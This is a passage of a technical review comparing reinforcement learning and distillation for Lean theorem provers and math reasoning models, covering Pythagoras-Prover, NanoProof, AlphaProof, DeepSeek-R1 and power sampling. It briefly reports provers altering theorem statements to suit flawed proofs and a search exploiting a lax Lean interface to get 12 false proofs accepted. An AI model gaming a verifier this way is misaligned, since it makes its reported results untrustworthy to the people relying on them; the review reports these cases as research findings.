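The small number of attempts makes this more plausible. GRPO most clearly improved Goedel-Prover-V2's success at the first attempt, and Leang and colleagues gave the model only two attempts for most statements. Suppose, for illustration, that GRPO raised its chance of proving some theorem from 10% to 30% per attempt. Two attempts would then succeed 51% of the time, up from 19%, and more than twice as many theorems of this kind would enter the corpus. With hundreds of attempts, the difference would nearly vanish.

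The two explanations are compatible, since a better teacher is one way to get a better corpus. But both depend on the supervised models having had little room to improve, and they had plenty, since the final models solved 17 more miniF2F problems than they did at the 4B size and 14 more at the 32B size. It is unclear why GRPO didn't achieve these gains.

One reason, Leang and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper, is that Lean's verdict is a single bit and gives little guidance about the many different proofs that would be equally valid. The measure may matter too, because GRPO tends to help most when a model gets one attempt and less when it gets 32, and the published scores for these models all use 32 or more.

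GRPO can also add little to a prover that had no GRPO-trained teacher. It raised V1.5-SFT's miniF2F score by only 1.8 points at 32 attempts. A modest gain is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Separating the two explanations would require rebuilding the corpus with a teacher from before GRPO training, or running reinforcement learning and distillation from the same starting model.

### Self-distillation after GRPO

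The last stage used about 2 million examples. A Qwen model rewrote each theorem in the corpus in five ways, for example by generalizing it or turning one proof step into a separate lemma. The GRPO-trained Pythagoras-Prover then wrote one proof for each new theorem, and each size of model trained on its own proofs. Leang and colleagues did not check these proofs in Lean because of the cost, and instead kept each proof that addressed the intended statement. In a random sample of 2,000 that they tested later, 87.8% compiled, which suggests that more than 200,000 of the training proofs were wrong.

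The paper credits self-distillation with gains of 6.97 points for the 4B model and 5.73 for the 32B, but its ablation compares the supervised model with the finished one, and GRPO came in between. The last training set also included verified proofs collected during GRPO. The gains therefore combine the effects of GRPO and self-distillation. The paper says its ablation quantifies each stage, but the table has no row for the model after GRPO and before self-distillation.

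There is a mathematical reason to doubt that self-distillation produced the whole gain. If a model π samples answers in the ordinary way and trains on all of them, the average gradient at the start is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training a model on its own answers teaches it nothing on average, because it already matches them, even when the theorems are new. STP avoids this by selecting only accepted proofs, but here Lean selected almost nothing.

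Other departures from plain sampling could have supplied a signal. Leang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unusual choices more likely, and cut off the least likely tokens at each step. The model therefore trained on a somewhat different distribution from its own. The check on statements may also have contributed. Leang and colleagues noticed that a prover can learn to alter a theorem to suit a flawed proof, and their evaluation counts an altered theorem as a failure, so removing such answers from the training data would raise the score directly. It would also select among the model's own outputs, though less strictly than checking proofs in Lean.

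If these effects were small, then GRPO contributed more than the word "modest" suggests. A score for the checkpoint after GRPO would settle this.

The finished 32B model beats its teacher by 1.7 points at 32 attempts, or about four problems. When Leang and colleagues reran Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, it solved all but one of the problems its teacher solved, plus eight more. Inheritance from the teacher would produce this overlap, but the overlap is weak evidence of inheritance because strong provers now get the same results on most of miniF2F. Four recent models all solved the same 83% of the problems and all failed on another 9%.

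To avoid this problem, Leang and colleagues built a harder version of the test set by rewriting its problems, partly with the same five kinds of change. Every prover they tested was less accurate on it. The 32B student fell to 85.0% and its teacher to 83.6%, so the student still led. But the student had trained on theorems rewritten by much the same method, while the teacher had trained on easier and harder variants made in a different way.

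### What the Qwen3 starting weights contained

Both provers started from Qwen3 models, so skill gained from reward could also have reached them through their starting weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the suffix "Base" for models that have only been pre-trained. Neither team uses that suffix for its starting weights, and Leang and colleagues describe their Qwen model as pre-trained and post-trained. The provers therefore almost certainly started from the post-trained chat and reasoning models.

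Qwen3-32B went through four stages of training after pre-training. The Qwen team first fine-tuned it on long solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then applied GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Supervised training then combined its reasoning mode with a faster mode for direct answers. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools. The Qwen3 report doesn't give the effect of GRPO on the 32B model, but GRPO raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1%.

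The Qwen team trained the 4B and 8B models differently, starting with answers from larger Qwen3 models. The small models then wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The Qwen team says this took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage method. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Neither step used reward, but Qwen3-32B and the flagship had both been trained with it.

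So the 32B provers started from a reward-trained model and the smaller ones from students of reward-trained models. All of them fail Condition 3.

Pythagoras-Prover probably inherited its long reasoning from Qwen3, whose weights it started from, although the GRPO stage could also have lengthened its answers. Its supervised examples were no longer than 8,192 tokens, but the finished model wrote about 18,700 tokens per attempt on PutnamBench, so it can't have learned to reason at that length from those examples.

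Leang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter diffusion model, which fills in hidden parts of a proof in blocks instead of writing it from left to right. It used the same self-distillation data and scored 63.3% on miniF2F at 32 attempts, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary 4B model. A shorter length limit explains a good part of the gap, since the ordinary model also did much worse when retrained with that limit. Leang and colleagues attribute the rest to Qwen3's more extensive training, but the two models also differ in training objective, so the comparison is only a rough indication that the starting weights matter.

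A better test would be to fine-tune Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B on the same proofs. The difference between the two students would show how much Qwen's post-training contributes to a prover. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### Who wrote the proofs in shared datasets

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) fine-tuned the 4B Pythagoras-Prover model on 5,000 examples built from the public dataset NuminaMath-LEAN, then applied 200 more steps of GRPO. The resulting model, Gobble-Prover-4B, is the fourth prover in a chain that began with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

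A developer can train on a teacher's proofs without ever running the teacher, because public datasets contain them. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) combined NuminaMath-LEAN with Goedel-Prover's training data and a set of proof repairs, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the valid proofs, and sampled new attempts from the fine-tuned model. The base model had not been through Qwen's post-training, but the fine-tuned model was still trained on proofs from the Goedel-Prover line, whose first teacher was V1.5-RL.

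Newer collections are larger and harder to trace. *OProver* (2026) introduces OProofs, which combines public Lean resources with proofs from the project's own models and grows as the prover improves. By contrast, *NanoProof* (2026) provides LeanTree, a dataset taken entirely from Mathlib.

The table lists the main datasets and the likely source of each one's proofs. The entry for Goedel-Pset-v1-solved is inferred from how Lin and colleagues trained their prover, and the entry for the STP dataset from how Dong and Ma trained theirs.

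| Dataset | Contents | Who wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Pset-v1-solved | Solved problems from the first Goedel-Prover's collection | Probably V1.5-RL and the students that followed it |
| STP dataset | Proofs from STP's self-play | Probably successive STP checkpoints, which began from V1.5-SFT |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | Mathematics problems in Lean | Unclear; people annotated a subset by hand, which may refer to the statements only |
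| Pythagoras-Prover's verified corpus (2026) | About 840,000 proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
| OProofs (2026) | 6.86 million proofs of 1.77 million statements | The project's provers and the authors of earlier public datasets, in unknown shares |
| LeanTree (2026) | 92,927 proof trees | Mathlib's human contributors |

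## NanoProof and AlphaProof: provers that start from human proofs

The provers described so far all learned from a reward-trained model, from many rounds of their own accepted proofs, or from both. In *NanoProof*, Matěj Kripner and Milan Straka of Charles University in Prague first trained a prover from scratch on web text and on LeanTree, their dataset of human proofs from Mathlib, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The checkpoint between those two stages comes closest yet to a prover that learned only by predicting what people wrote. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system whose search they copied, went through similar stages with far more compute.

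### From web text to human proof steps

NanoProof is a 1-billion-parameter network pretrained on 10 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, an Nvidia collection of web text about mathematics and code. Kripner and Straka then fine-tuned it on single steps of human proofs. Each example contains a proof state (the goals still to prove and the facts available), the tactic the human author used, and the depth of the remaining proof. A tactic is a command that carries out one step, such as rewriting an expression or splitting a proof into cases.

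Mathlib's contributors often pack several proof steps into one line, so the extraction tool splits these lines into separate steps and replays the result in Lean. It left out 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs because it could not verify the converted version. The rest gave 287,000 steps, with 258,000 used for training and 29,000 for validation.

After this stage, NanoProof was a supervised prover that came close to meeting all four conditions. Its loss contained no reward, it did not start from earlier weights, and Lean had checked only human proofs, so no one had selected among proofs sampled from a model. The depth labels only described human proofs at this stage. They resemble a reward, but the network was trained to predict the depth and was not trained to reduce it.

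The main doubt is about the web text. Kripner and Straka don't discuss whether language models wrote or cleaned any of it. The collection dates from 2025, so some pages probably contain answers from chat models, as DeepSeek found in the pre-training data for V3-Base. If Nvidia also used a reward-trained model to clean the pages, that model's wording would be in the training text too. The model would pass on little skill by restoring broken formulas and might pass on more by rewriting solutions, but on a strict reading either would break Condition 2. Models may also have helped write a few recent Mathlib proofs.

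Repeating the supervised stage with web pages collected before chat models were common would remove most of this doubt. The whole stage took 16.3 hours on four A100 processors, or about 65 processor-hours, so a university group could repeat it.

### What the loop optimizes

In the loop, NanoProof tries to prove 96,967 machine-translated statements from NuminaMath-LEAN. For each proof state, the network suggests several tactics, Lean runs them, and the search drops those that fail. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, the search can work on each separately. For example, to prove that n·m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, a prover can consider whether each number is zero, which gives four smaller goals.

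The search chooses which branch to extend next using the network's suggestions and its estimate of how much proof remains below each state, an output called the critic. A completed proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the depth of its tree, measured as the number of steps in the longest branch. This reward favors short proofs and proofs that divide the work into parallel branches.

One might expect training to push the weights directly toward higher reward, as GRPO does. But the loop stores the successful proofs and uses their steps as further training data. For a state s, a tactic a and a remaining depth d, the loss is in outline

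$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a \mid s) - \lambda \log p_\theta(d \mid s),$$

where λ sets the weight of the critic's prediction and was 0.01 in fine-tuning. Both terms are predictions. Reward affects the weights through the choice of examples, since only successful searches supply new ones and the critic steers the search toward short proofs.

An editing program shortens the proofs that the network's search finds before the network trains on them. It removes one step at a time and keeps the change if the remaining proof still works in Lean. In one run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. It cut a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 steps to three.

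The loop then repeats with the updated network. Each cycle collects 100 new proof steps and makes two updates, each on 256 examples. Human steps make up a tenth of the data. A scheduling rule favors theorems that the prover solves only some of the time. Kripner and Straka call this reinforcement learning, and it fits the definition of reward optimization, as does STP's long loop of expert iteration.

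The loop selects for whatever proofs the checking software accepts. An early version of the interface to Lean didn't pass each step through Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, and it accepted 12 false proofs that NanoProof's search found for miniF2F validation problems. Kripner and Straka fixed the checks and verified all the final proofs separately in Lean.

### The scores before and after

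The finished prover solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test set, about 124 problems, at pass@16 with 512 search iterations per attempt, or up to 8,192 per problem. An iteration is much smaller than a whole-proof attempt, since the network normally suggests six tactics of at most 24 tokens each. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, with seven times as many parameters, scored 50.0% with 32 whole proofs per problem, but the search methods and benchmark versions differ too much for a close comparison.

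Three runs of the loop averaged 51.3% on the validation set with 256 iterations, and their scores were within half a point of each other. All three started from the same supervised checkpoint, so the agreement shows that the loop is stable but gives little information about how much the supervised stage might vary.

That checkpoint's score is the most interesting one here, but *NanoProof* shows it only as the starting point of a graph, without a number, so no exact figure has been published for what prediction from human proofs achieved or what the loop added. As with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's missing checkpoint, scores at several search budgets would show whether the training mainly saved search time.

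Search accounts for part of the final result. The network often suggests the same tactic several times, so Kripner and Straka limited how often its suggestions for a state could begin with the same token. This raised the validation score by 2.0 points with 16 iterations, without changing the weights. The final test used nearly as much compute as the whole supervised stage. A score for "prediction plus a verifier" can depend heavily on the program around the predictor, so a comparison needs to use the same program on both sides.

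### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had learned chess and Go through self-play. The prover first learned from about 300,000 lines of human-written proof in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning then trained it further, treating each proof step as a move in a game and a proof that Lean accepts as a win.

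The commentary *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out that a prover must be given theorems to practice on, whereas a game generates its own positions. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate large numbers of problems into Lean. If reinforcement learning had shaped that version of Gemini, a reward-trained model helped determine which problems AlphaProof practiced on, though it did not write the proofs. NanoProof's loop has the same weakness because its statements were also machine-translated.

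AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal, according to Nature Asia (2025). This result came after AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning and a further round on variants of each problem it was trying to solve, so we can't infer from it how many problems the network could have solved after learning only from people.

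AlphaProof's stages used unequal amounts of compute. Kripner and Straka list its reported use of Google's TPU chips by stage and estimate the number of operations from the chips' peak speed. The table applies the same conversion to each stage and gives the results in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Stage | NanoProof | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 7.3 × 10⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁸ |
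| Main reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹² |
| Translating problems into Lean | used an existing dataset | 7.9 × 10¹² |
| Testing on 244 problems | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 9.7 × 10¹² |

The figure for AlphaProof's supervised training, 10 TPU-days, comes from an entry for "base training" and may not cover all its pre-training. By that figure, AlphaProof had about 11 times as much supervised training as NanoProof. It also had about 25,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The two systems learned from a similar number of human proof steps and search in much the same way, yet NanoProof is not strong enough for Olympiad problems. This suggests that AlphaProof gained most of its skill after the supervised stage.

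AlphaProof is still a poor test of prediction against reward. Its main reinforcement learning took 80,000 TPU-days, 8,000 times as much compute as the base training. Even an exact before-and-after score would compare a short period of prediction on a small library with an enormous search over new problems. A new model trained only to predict the proofs found in that search might have benefited just as much from some of them, but AlphaProof would then be its teacher, which brings back the original confound.

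### Earlier provers trained on human proofs

Before strong provers could generate training proofs, provers usually learned from human ones. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) used a language model to write proof steps in Metamath, another formal language. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021) applied the method to Lean, training on Mathlib and on extra prediction tasks taken from the same human proofs. Its model proved one test theorem in a single line using a lemma whose name, in the form used there, never appeared in the training data, so it could do more than repeat memorized tactics. In 2022, OpenAI reported 41.2% on miniF2F, up from a previous best of 29.3%, with a prover that also trained on each new proof it found, so the record no longer came from human proofs alone. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) released the open-source ReProver in *Retrieval-Augmented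 Prover (ReProver)*. It looks up relevant lemmas before it suggests a step. They trained it on Mathlib, starting from ByT5, a small Google language model that predates the wide use of chat models. ReProver's lineage is therefore cleaner than NanoProof's, and its supervised training arguably satisfies all four conditions without the doubt about web text.

### Too few proofs, or a limit of prediction?

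If provers trained on human proofs do much worse than reward-trained ones, the obvious explanation is that people have not written enough proofs. Google DeepMind says the shortage of human-written formal data was what had held machine learning back in this field. Mathlib contains about 255,000 proofs. ReProver's training set had 112,000 theorems and 57 million tokens, and *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) argues that no language model should be expected to perform well after training on so little data. By comparison, Goedel-Prover's final training set contained about nine model-written proofs for each theorem from Mathlib.

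The kind of proof in the training data can affect a prover's score, as well as the number. When Lin and colleagues added Mathlib, a library of general mathematics, to their training data, their miniF2F score fell. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, a paper on an earlier prover that improved through expert iteration, describes competition problems like those in miniF2F as extremely scarce in formal libraries. NanoProof's loop supplied practice on this kind of problem, so the loop that improved its miniF2F score added more data, more suitable data and selection by reward all at once.

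I find this reply a fairly persuasive explanation of why the early provers were weak. It's less clear that more human proofs of the same kind would have helped. Before fine-tuning, Kripner and Straka tried extra training on 64 million tokens of raw Lean code from GitHub, slightly more text than ReProver's whole training set, and saw no improvement. But they did not try a larger set of carefully prepared proof steps.

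A direct test would fine-tune the same network on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the human steps, and give each version the same search. Scores of this sort often follow a rough power law, in which the share of problems a model fails to solve is

$$F(n) = a\,n^{-b}$$

after training on n steps. The last doubling of the data then shows how far prediction is from running out of room.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network fails on 70% of problems after training on all 258,000 steps, and that the finished loop lowers this to 49%. If the network had failed on 75% with half the steps, matching the loop would take about 36 times as much human data, or 9 million steps. If it had failed on 71%, matching the loop would take about 37 million times as much. The first result would point to a shortage of human proofs, while the second would suggest that more proofs of this kind are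 nearly useless, either because they are the wrong kind or because the network can't learn enough from them through prediction alone.

Researchers could separate those two explanations by training one copy of the supervised network on human proofs of competition problems and another on the loop's own proofs of the same statements, for the same number of steps. If the copies scored alike, the loop's advantage would lie in supplying suitable proofs, and it wouldn't matter much that a reward-guided search had written them. People formalized part of NuminaMath-LEAN by hand, and that part could be a starting point if it contains enough complete human proofs.

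Nobody seems to have published either comparison for Lean. Kripner and Straka lacked the compute for most controlled comparisons and ran only the one on varied tactics. The data-quantity test would need fairly little compute, though, because all the versions could share the same base training, and testing each one on miniF2F at the full search budget takes about 44 processor-hours.

The closest experiment is in *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, which generates additional training data automatically. It explores chains of proof steps between Lean states and turns them into new theorems, with the steps as their proofs. The paper calls ReProver the "previous state-of-the-art", so it evidently presents its own prover as stronger. An improvement from such data would support the scarcity explanation, but the generated theorems differ in kind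 from human ones, so the experiment changes both the type and amount of data.

Even if scarcity explains the whole gap, a developer who wants to avoid reward would still need many more proofs. In the more favorable of the two invented cases, people would have to write 36 times as many proof steps as NanoProof took from Mathlib. A developer who can't wait for that must get the proofs from a machine, and the most productive machines are currently reward-trained provers. Exploring proof states could supply proofs without relying on those provers, provided that the program choosing the steps hasn't learned from reward and the theorems it produces are worth learning from.

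## Reinforcement learning and distillation compared from the same starting model

If reinforcement learning only raises the probability of proofs that a supervised model could already sample, then a supervised teacher with enough attempts could replace a reward-trained one. The confound matters more if reinforcement learning leads a model to proofs that the starting model would almost never produce. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary mathematics problems, where researchers have trained the same starting model in different ways.

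### A 32B model trained with reward and by imitation

*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares reinforcement learning and distillation on two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

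| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answer | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every benchmark, and its 72.6% on AIME is close to R1's 79.8%. A supervised model taught by R1 can therefore score 25 points higher on AIME than a reward-trained model with the same starting model. DeepSeek recommends distillation as the cheaper method for small models, but says further progress may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

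The comparison does not include a teacher of R1's size trained without reinforcement learning. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the student, so the student could have benefited from R1's reinforcement learning, its size, or both. To test this, DeepSeek could have had V3-Base, the pre-trained model R1 started from, attempt the same problems, and then trained a third copy of Qwen2.5-32B on the correct solutions.

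The result also depends on the teacher and the reinforcement learning recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite order on the same 32B base model, where a strong reinforcement-trained version outperformed a distilled one.

Qwen2.5's pre-training text could have included reasoning by earlier models, so the reinforcement-trained copy may also have learned by imitation. DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The gain therefore did not require long traces from reasoning models, although the pre-training text may still have contained answers from older chat models.

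### Whether the base model already has the solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or only makes it produce existing ones more often. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and gave both versions the same prompt and many attempts at each problem.

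The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook two stronger reinforcement-trained models, one of which had started nearly 30 points ahead.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score with one attempt per problem but lower it with many. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and a second in 5%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average score with one attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, it falls from 98% to 53%, because the reinforcement-trained model almost never solves the second problem.

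In ordinary mathematics, some of the base model's successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, they could judge only six such problems and found a sound solution to five.

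They also checked how probable the reinforcement-trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers resembled ones the base model would often write, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem. This result supports the claim that reinforcement learning reuses existing reasoning, but doesn't establish it for problems where the base model nearly always fails.

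Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It scored well above the base model no matter how many attempts each was given. They conclude that distillation can teach a student new ways of reasoning, which the reinforcement learning they studied could not do.

The student learned new things from a reward-trained teacher, but this doesn't necessarily make the confound worse, because the two findings together suggest that what it learned may not have come from reward. If reinforcement learning added few solutions to V3-Base, then most of what R1 taught the 7B model was already within reach of V3-Base, and with enough sampling a supervised teacher of that size could have supplied it. This argument may not hold at R1's scale. Yue and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning on models of at most 32 billion parameters, and R1 is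 far larger and had much more reinforcement learning.

### Longer training and a closer look at individual tokens

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out, but in one of their runs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt and fell steadily with 256 as training continued. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training helped slightly, but the base model still had a higher success rate when given enough attempts. They did not test whether much longer training would reverse this result.

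*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a more direct reply. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve with many samples, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the teacher's guidance adds outside knowledge, so the result does not show that reward alone expanded the range of problems the models could solve. It is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view that a teacher supplies new solutions and reinforcement learning makes them reliable.

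Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without a prior supervised stage, and tested the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then combined the two models in a hybrid, which compares their most likely next tokens at each step, given the text so far. If these differ, the hybrid takes the token from the reinforcement-trained model, and otherwise it samples from the base model.

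| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the base and GRPO-trained models performed equally well, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the GRPO-trained model, and in the main experiment it recovered 90.5% of GRPO's gain at one attempt. These tokens also changed what the base model wrote after them. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice as long as the base model's.

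Many of these choices are hard to reproduce without reward training. The GRPO-trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The GRPO-trained model also tends to write "Wait", but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful hybrid answers, about three quarters of the meaningful replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

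The hybrid's result at 256 attempts complicates the argument from Yue and colleagues. The hybrid beat the GRPO-trained model by about 6 points, so that model's token choices were useful in ways not reflected in its own score with many attempts. A student trained on the outputs of a reward-trained teacher might also combine the teacher's choices with some of the variety of the student's starting weights. If so, comparing the teacher with its base at large k would underestimate what the student can learn from the teacher. The experiment does not test such a student, and the hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero (−0.3 to 10.7 points).

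### Getting more from the base model by sampling

Instead of taking many independent samples, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample more carefully from the base model. If p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to a complete answer y to a question x, they sample from a distribution proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4,$$

which makes answers that the model already considers likely much more frequent. The method needs no training, reward or verifier.

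Sampling from the powered distribution differs from lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model choose likelier tokens. Suppose a model gives probability 40% to one answer that begins with A and 30% to each of two answers that begin with B. Lowering the temperature by a factor of four makes B the first token 84% of the time, because the two B answers are more likely in total. Sampling from the powered distribution with an exponent of four produces the A answer 61% of the time, because the exponent applies to the probabilities of complete answers.

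There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and uses the model to rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or discards the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, and repeats this as the answer grows.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question. They trained the GRPO version on mathematics problems only.

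| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered most of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and did better than GRPO on programming. Its outputs were also more varied, and it beat the GRPO-trained model whenever both had several attempts. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent gain on this model was therefore available from that change alone.

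Some of power sampling's larger wins over GRPO are weaker evidence than they appear. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval and GRPO scored 13.4%, but the GRPO training run had failed, lowering the model's score from 21.3%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling helped much less on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the 4B base model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after GRPO. On AIME 2025, power sampling reached 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token. Even on MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for the three models they tested.

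Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favors likely tokens. With low-temperature sampling as the baseline, power sampling recovered about 60% and 70% of the gain from GRPO on MATH-500 for Karan and Du's two Qwen models, still far above the 18% to 27% in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results. The studies also used different models, reinforcement learning recipes and limits on answer length. Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,072 for Karan and Du, and found that power sampling on AIME nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion.

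The method's computational overhead also grows with answer length. For an answer of T tokens, it generates roughly NT/4B times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites at each stage and B is the number of tokens added per stage. With Karan and Du's settings of N = 10 and B = 192, the ratio was about 9 for their 679-token answers on MATH-500. It would be about 59 for a prover that writes 4,500 tokens, as the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does when it reasons first.

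Later samplers are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many answers in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, restarts the rewriting at points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain and reports better results than with random restarts.

A developer who wants to avoid reward could use power sampling as a teacher. A supervised prover would write proofs slowly with the sampler, and a student would learn to write similar proofs quickly. Unlike expert iteration, this wouldn't require Lean to select the training proofs, so it might satisfy even Condition 4. Its usefulness would depend on whether the proofs a prover assigns high probability to are also correct, which Karan and Du did not test in Lean.

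### The evidence from Lean

In Lean, a prover can't get credit for guessing a number, so its scores with many attempts are easier to interpret. Even so, two experiments that started from DeepSeek's V1.5-SFT disagree. He and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the model's score with many attempts, while Xin and colleagues found that it raised that score on miniF2F.

The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting weights could explain some of this, since DeepSeek used one and a strong penalty prevented the loss in Kruszewski and colleagues' tests. But when Yue and colleagues tried a much weaker penalty on mathematics problems, it lowered the score at 128 attempts. So the effect probably depends on the penalty's strength and the rest of the training setup.

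Kimina-Prover trains a teacher from Qwen2.5-72B with large-scale reinforcement learning, then distills it into a 7-billion-parameter student. The table compares their miniF2F scores.

| Attempts per problem | Distilled student, 7B | Reward-trained teacher, 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.9% | 0.4 points |
| 32 | 63.1% | 68.9% | 5.8 points |
| 1,024 | 70.8% | 77.9% | 7.1 points |

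With one attempt per problem, the student scores within one problem of a teacher ten times its size, so training on prediction alone was enough for it to learn nearly all of the teacher's first-attempt skill. But the teacher gains more from extra attempts, and with 1,024 per problem it solves about 17 more problems than the student.

Model size makes this gap hard to interpret. A 72B model can store more lemmas and unusual methods, so it may produce more varied proofs regardless of its training. The student may also have seen mostly the teacher's common proofs and missed the rare ones that matter at 1,024 attempts. Or the teacher may have gained an ability from reinforcement learning that the student didn't learn by imitation. Distilling the teacher into Qwen2.5-72B would remove the size difference, and a smaller gap would suggest that size was the main cause.

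*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) provides a partial check by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled 7B model. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 2.4 points at 32 attempts. A version that includes Lean's feedback in the model's reasoning added 5.3 points, nearly as much as the gap between student and teacher. The 7B model's size therefore doesn't prevent it from getting close to the teacher's score at 32 attempts. However, the second version received Lean's feedback while it was still writing, unlike the original student and teacher.

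The 2.4-point gain also shows that reinforcement learning could still improve the model after it had learned from a reward-trained teacher. This fits the modest gains Leang and colleagues found with Pythagoras-Prover.

### Feedback Distillation and GRPO

Narozniak and colleagues compared GRPO with Feedback Distillation, their method of training a student model on advice from either Claude or a frozen copy of the student. Training on Claude's advice and then applying GRPO scored 16 points higher than GRPO alone.

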